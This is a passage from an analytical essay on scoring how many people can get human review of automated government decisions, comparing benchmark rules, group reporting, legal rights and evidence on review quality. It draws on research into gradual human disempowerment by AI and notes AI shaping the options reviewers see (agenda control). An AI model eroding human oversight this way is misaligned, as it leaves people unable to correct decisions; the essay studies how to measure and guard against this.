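Under the OECD's colour scheme, the society would still be rated at an intermediate distance from the target if the benchmark is recalculated, but far from it if the benchmark is frozen.

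Recomputing earlier years, as the SDSN does, would reveal the decline. If the later bounds of 60 and 10 applied to both years, the society's score would fall from 100 to 60. Readers who compared the two original editions would see 60 both times. The Global Index on Responsible AI is more likely to hide such a decline, because Adeleke and colleagues scale most of its enabling conditions from the worst country in the data to the best. If the rule of law weakened equally everywhere, every country's score for it would stay the same.

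Frozen bounds miss some losses too. The lowest society falls from 30 to 10 and scores 0 both times. A leader that slipped from 90 to 80 would keep its 100, because it would still meet the frozen target. For an indicator that is already a percentage, statisticians can avoid both problems by setting the bounds at 0 and 100. The score is then the share of people who can get a review, and the society's score falls from 60 to 40.

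### When only some societies lose influence

Suppose instead that only the bottom five societies lose 20 points. The top-five average stays at 80, the lower bound falls to 10, and the recalculated score of the society now at 40 is:

100 × (40 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10) = 42.9

The score drops from 60 to 42.9, so a recalculated benchmark does show when some societies fall behind the leaders. But it understates the loss, since the score would drop to 20 with a frozen benchmark. The gap doubles in percentage points, but in OECD-style units it grows only from 1.06 to 1.43 and stays in the intermediate band, because the wider spread raises the standard deviation to 28.02.

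If only the top five lose 20 points, the score of the society at 60 rises from 60 to 94, even though its own result hasn't changed. The five best results are now 70, 65, 60, 60 and 55, which average 62.

The choice of rule depends heavily on which pattern is more likely. The competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe would produce a shared decline. They also describe a world in which some countries give up part of the economic benefit to keep people in charge, while the most powerful economies have the most disempowered populations. A recalculated benchmark would reveal the loss of influence in those economies only as long as the other countries kept people in charge.

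The recalculated rule still has advantages. Statisticians can apply it as soon as they have data, without waiting for a treaty or for research, and the leaders' results suggest what other governments could do now. But a leader may be doing well because it has automated very little. An office that automates 500 simple decisions a year can easily offer everyone a review, but that is weak evidence of what an office that automates 5 million could offer.

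### Two groups behind one average

As with clean water, a national figure of 60 percent can hide a neglected group. Suppose two thirds of the people affected belong to a group in which 80 percent can get a review, and one third to a group in which only 20 percent can. For every 300 people:

| Group | People affected | Can get a review | Cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Minority | 100 | 20 | 80 |
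| Total | 300 | 180 (60%) | 120 |

The minority makes up a third of the people affected and two thirds of those without a review. A universal target alone wouldn't show this, because the dashboard would only report that the country as a whole is 40 points short. Reporting the groups separately would show that the majority is 20 points short and the minority 80. If the target were instead a best-performer benchmark of 80, the majority would have met it, and the 40 people in the majority without a review would not be counted in the shortfall. A universal target still counts them, because it applies to each person and therefore to each group.

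Separate reporting matters just as much when scores fall. The national figure would fall to 40 percent if the majority dropped to 50 and the minority stayed at 20, or if the majority dropped to 60 and the minority to zero. In the second case the minority would have nobody to turn to, and the national figure alone wouldn't show it.

### The case for a universal target

European law comes closest to an official universal target for this indicator. Where the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a machine alone to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, the person affected has a right to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes these rights and the right under the EU's AI Act to an explanation of the role that certain high-risk systems played in a decision. An explanation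 wouldn't count towards this indicator, though it could help someone ask for a review.

Other governments have adopted similar rules. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Of the 19 policies Green discusses on fully automated decisions, 12 give people a right to human intervention afterwards. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) goes further, proposing real human oversight of every consequential decision about a person's rights or well-being, with accessible ways to challenge errors.

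If everyone within a law's scope has the right, 100 percent is the obvious target value. The SDSN's rules would give the same number, and the moral argument is the same as for clean water.

However, the GDPR right applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that it affects very few automated decisions. Green points out that an agency can escape such rules, at least on their literal wording, by having a person approve decisions without really considering them. Suppose 100 people receive automated decisions and 60 of them can get a review. If the agency pays a clerk to click "approve" on the other 40, those decisions are no longer solely automated, so they leave the count, and the result rises from 60 out of 100 to 60 out of 60.

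The UK's data protection regulator rejects this reading because the GDPR rule still covers a decision that a human merely rubber-stamps. A dashboard could close the gap by counting every decision that AI makes or largely determines, although someone would have to judge what "largely" means. A demanding target also strengthens the motive for such tricks. Kulveit and colleagues warn that limits on AI sacrifice some of its value, and that the more value they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get around them.

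### Whether reviews protect people

Access to water is good for almost everyone who gets it, but human review helps only if the reviewer tends to improve the decision. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) considers four general justifications for a right to have a person decide: greater accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and wider effects on society. Huq finds none of them sufficient and instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises this as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

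This challenges the indicator itself. If reviewers often make decisions worse, 100 percent is no longer clearly better than 60, and the indicator loses its normative direction. On Huq's view, a dashboard should probably score how often the system is wrong.

Substantial evidence supports this challenge. Green reviews research showing that people defer to automated advice when it is wrong and override it when it is right. In one study, London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* adds that wealthier people are better able to appeal, so a right of appeal can leave disadvantaged groups with most of the uncorrected errors.

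A simple calculation shows when reviews do more harm than good. Suppose an office makes 100,000 automated decisions a year, of which 2,000 are wrong. Everyone can ask for a review and 5,000 people do, including 1,000 with a wrong decision. The reviewers correct 800 of those, but they also reverse some of the 4,000 correct decisions:

10% of correct decisions reversed: 2,000 − 800 + 400 = 1,600 errors left

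25% of correct decisions reversed: 2,000 − 800 + 1,000 = 2,200 errors left

Reviews reduce the total number of errors only if officials wrongly reverse fewer than 20 percent of the correct decisions they see. Even in the better case, reviews remove a net 400 errors. An audit that found a fault in the software and cut the error rate from 2 percent to 1 percent would remove 1,000 errors, possibly at a lower cost. This is roughly why the Psyche essay favors mandatory audits or an ombudsman over individual appeals.

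But an uncorrected error is often worse than a wrong reversal. A wrong reversal usually means the office pays someone who didn't qualify, whereas an uncorrected error may leave someone without money for rent. (Exam grades are different, because when one student wrongly gains a grade, another can lose a university place.) Much of the research also concerns officials who second-guess a prediction, often with little more information than the machine had, whereas someone who appeals can bring new facts, such as a payslip missing from the system. Even Green's review includes some positive evidence, since staff using a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania caught many of its errors.

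The Psyche essay's main example arguably supports reviews. In 2013 the US state of Michigan introduced MiDAS, a system for handling unemployment claims. Of the 40,195 claims that its algorithm labelled fraudulent by 2015, about 85 percent were not. When people worked with the system, about 44 percent of the fraud findings were false. The essay fairly treats that as little better than a coin toss, but it is about half the machine's rate. The comparison isn't controlled, because the people may have handled different claims. Still, roughly 34,000 false accusations are a strong argument for an audit and for letting the accused reach an official who can withdraw the accusation.

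Human influence can also work as intended and produce a worse result. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, gave up a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes and then found far fewer of them. On a dashboard that keeps influence separate from welfare, the residents' influence would count in the city's favour.

These objections count more against offering a review of every trivial decision than against a universal target for serious ones. A review may not be worth its cost for a parking fine, but it probably is for the loss of a disability benefit. Limiting the indicator to decisions with serious effects, as European law does, would keep the target at 100 percent and avoid much of the expense.

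### Why there is no expert threshold yet

The threshold of 90 and the ten societies in this example are invented. Kulveit and colleagues list the question of which tipping points critically compromise human influence as open. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats this question as a research priority and adds that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military AI alone.

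Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, come closer to proposing target values. They model decisions using decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a choice. AI erodes human agency when these coalitions contain fewer people or more AI systems. In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. They recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation for democratic governance, military uses and critical infrastructure. They suggest that each minimum should depend on what legitimacy and reversibility require in that field, so their proposal might not yield one number for all public decisions even if it succeeded.

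In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) model how people lose skills as they delegate work to AI. They calibrate the model to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, and identify a critical threshold of about 0.85. This threshold doesn't support a target value of 85 or 90 percent for the share of people who should be able to get a review, because the model concerns the loss of human capability.

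Existing rules could provide another kind of threshold. In 2021 Canada required a person to make the final decision whenever a federal agency's automated system was likely to have a high impact. The OECD's broad definition of an expert threshold would probably allow a dashboard to use such a standard. However, a government's choice of a standard is not evidence that anything goes wrong below it.

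Evidence for a real threshold would have to connect levels of access to levels of harm, and the answer would depend on what reviews are for. Suppose a fault in a system wrongly affects 200 people, and one in 20 of those who can get a review asks for one. With access at 40 percent, each affected person has a 2 percent chance of triggering a review. The chance that at least one of them does is:

access at 40%: 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

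access at 10%: 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the purpose is to discover faults that affect many people, most of the benefit comes well below 90 percent. If it is to let each person correct an error in their own case, any level below 100 percent leaves someone out. Researchers could estimate the numbers in this calculation, but their estimates wouldn't settle which purpose to choose. The calculation also assumes that access is spread at random. If a fault affects only a group with no access to a review, nobody will trigger one, however high the national average is.

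### Measuring from a past year

We can freeze a benchmark without knowing the right level of human influence. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux argues that the trend matters most, since people can lose influence through many small steps that each make sense. Measuring from a fixed starting point makes that trend visible. In the ten-society example, only the scores with frozen bounds show the full loss.

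The starting year then matters a great deal. If statisticians began five years late, they would freeze the target value at 60 and the lower bound at 10. The society at 40 would start with a score of 60, and the earlier loss would never appear in the scores. This is a reason to collect a baseline soon, even with a rough indicator.

An early baseline still wouldn't show that the first year's level was good. The frozen target of 80 comes from what five governments were doing, and none of them had to justify leaving a fifth of people without a review. Offices that relied on human judgement may have been slow, prejudiced or impossible to challenge. It is useful to know whether a society has returned to its old level and so undone a loss, but people there might still have less influence than they should.

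A share can also stay constant while the problem grows. If 600 of the 1,000 people affected by automated decisions can get a review in the base year, the share is 60 percent. If the government later automates decisions about a million people and 600,000 of them can get a review, the share is still 60 percent, but the number who cannot has risen from 400 to 400,000. The dashboard should therefore publish the number of people affected next to the score.

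The quality of reviews may decline too. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that as AI takes over more of the thinking, the people who check it lose the first-hand knowledge they need to notice its mistakes. Suppose access stays at 60 percent, but reviewers who used to catch half of the wrong decisions now catch a quarter. Even if everyone with access asks for a review, the share of wrong decisions that officials correct falls from 30 to 15 percent, while the indicator doesn't change.

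Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide and how wide the AI's authority is. A falling override rate would be as ambiguous as a low number of successful appeals. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a LessWrong post, raises the same problem with measures of AI use in general, which often don't distinguish uses that give people more power from uses that take it away. The post proposes also interviewing the people involved and treats rubber-stamping as a possible sign of disempowerment.

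A more direct check would be to slip files with known errors into reviewers' work and count how many they correct. A commenter on the post warns that such tests can miss institutional failures, such as an agency that recognises a mistake but won't act for fear of liability. They could also miss what Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control, in which AI shapes the options people see. An official who reads only the AI's summary of a file might uphold a wrong decision in good faith, and the claimant would still count as having had access to a review.
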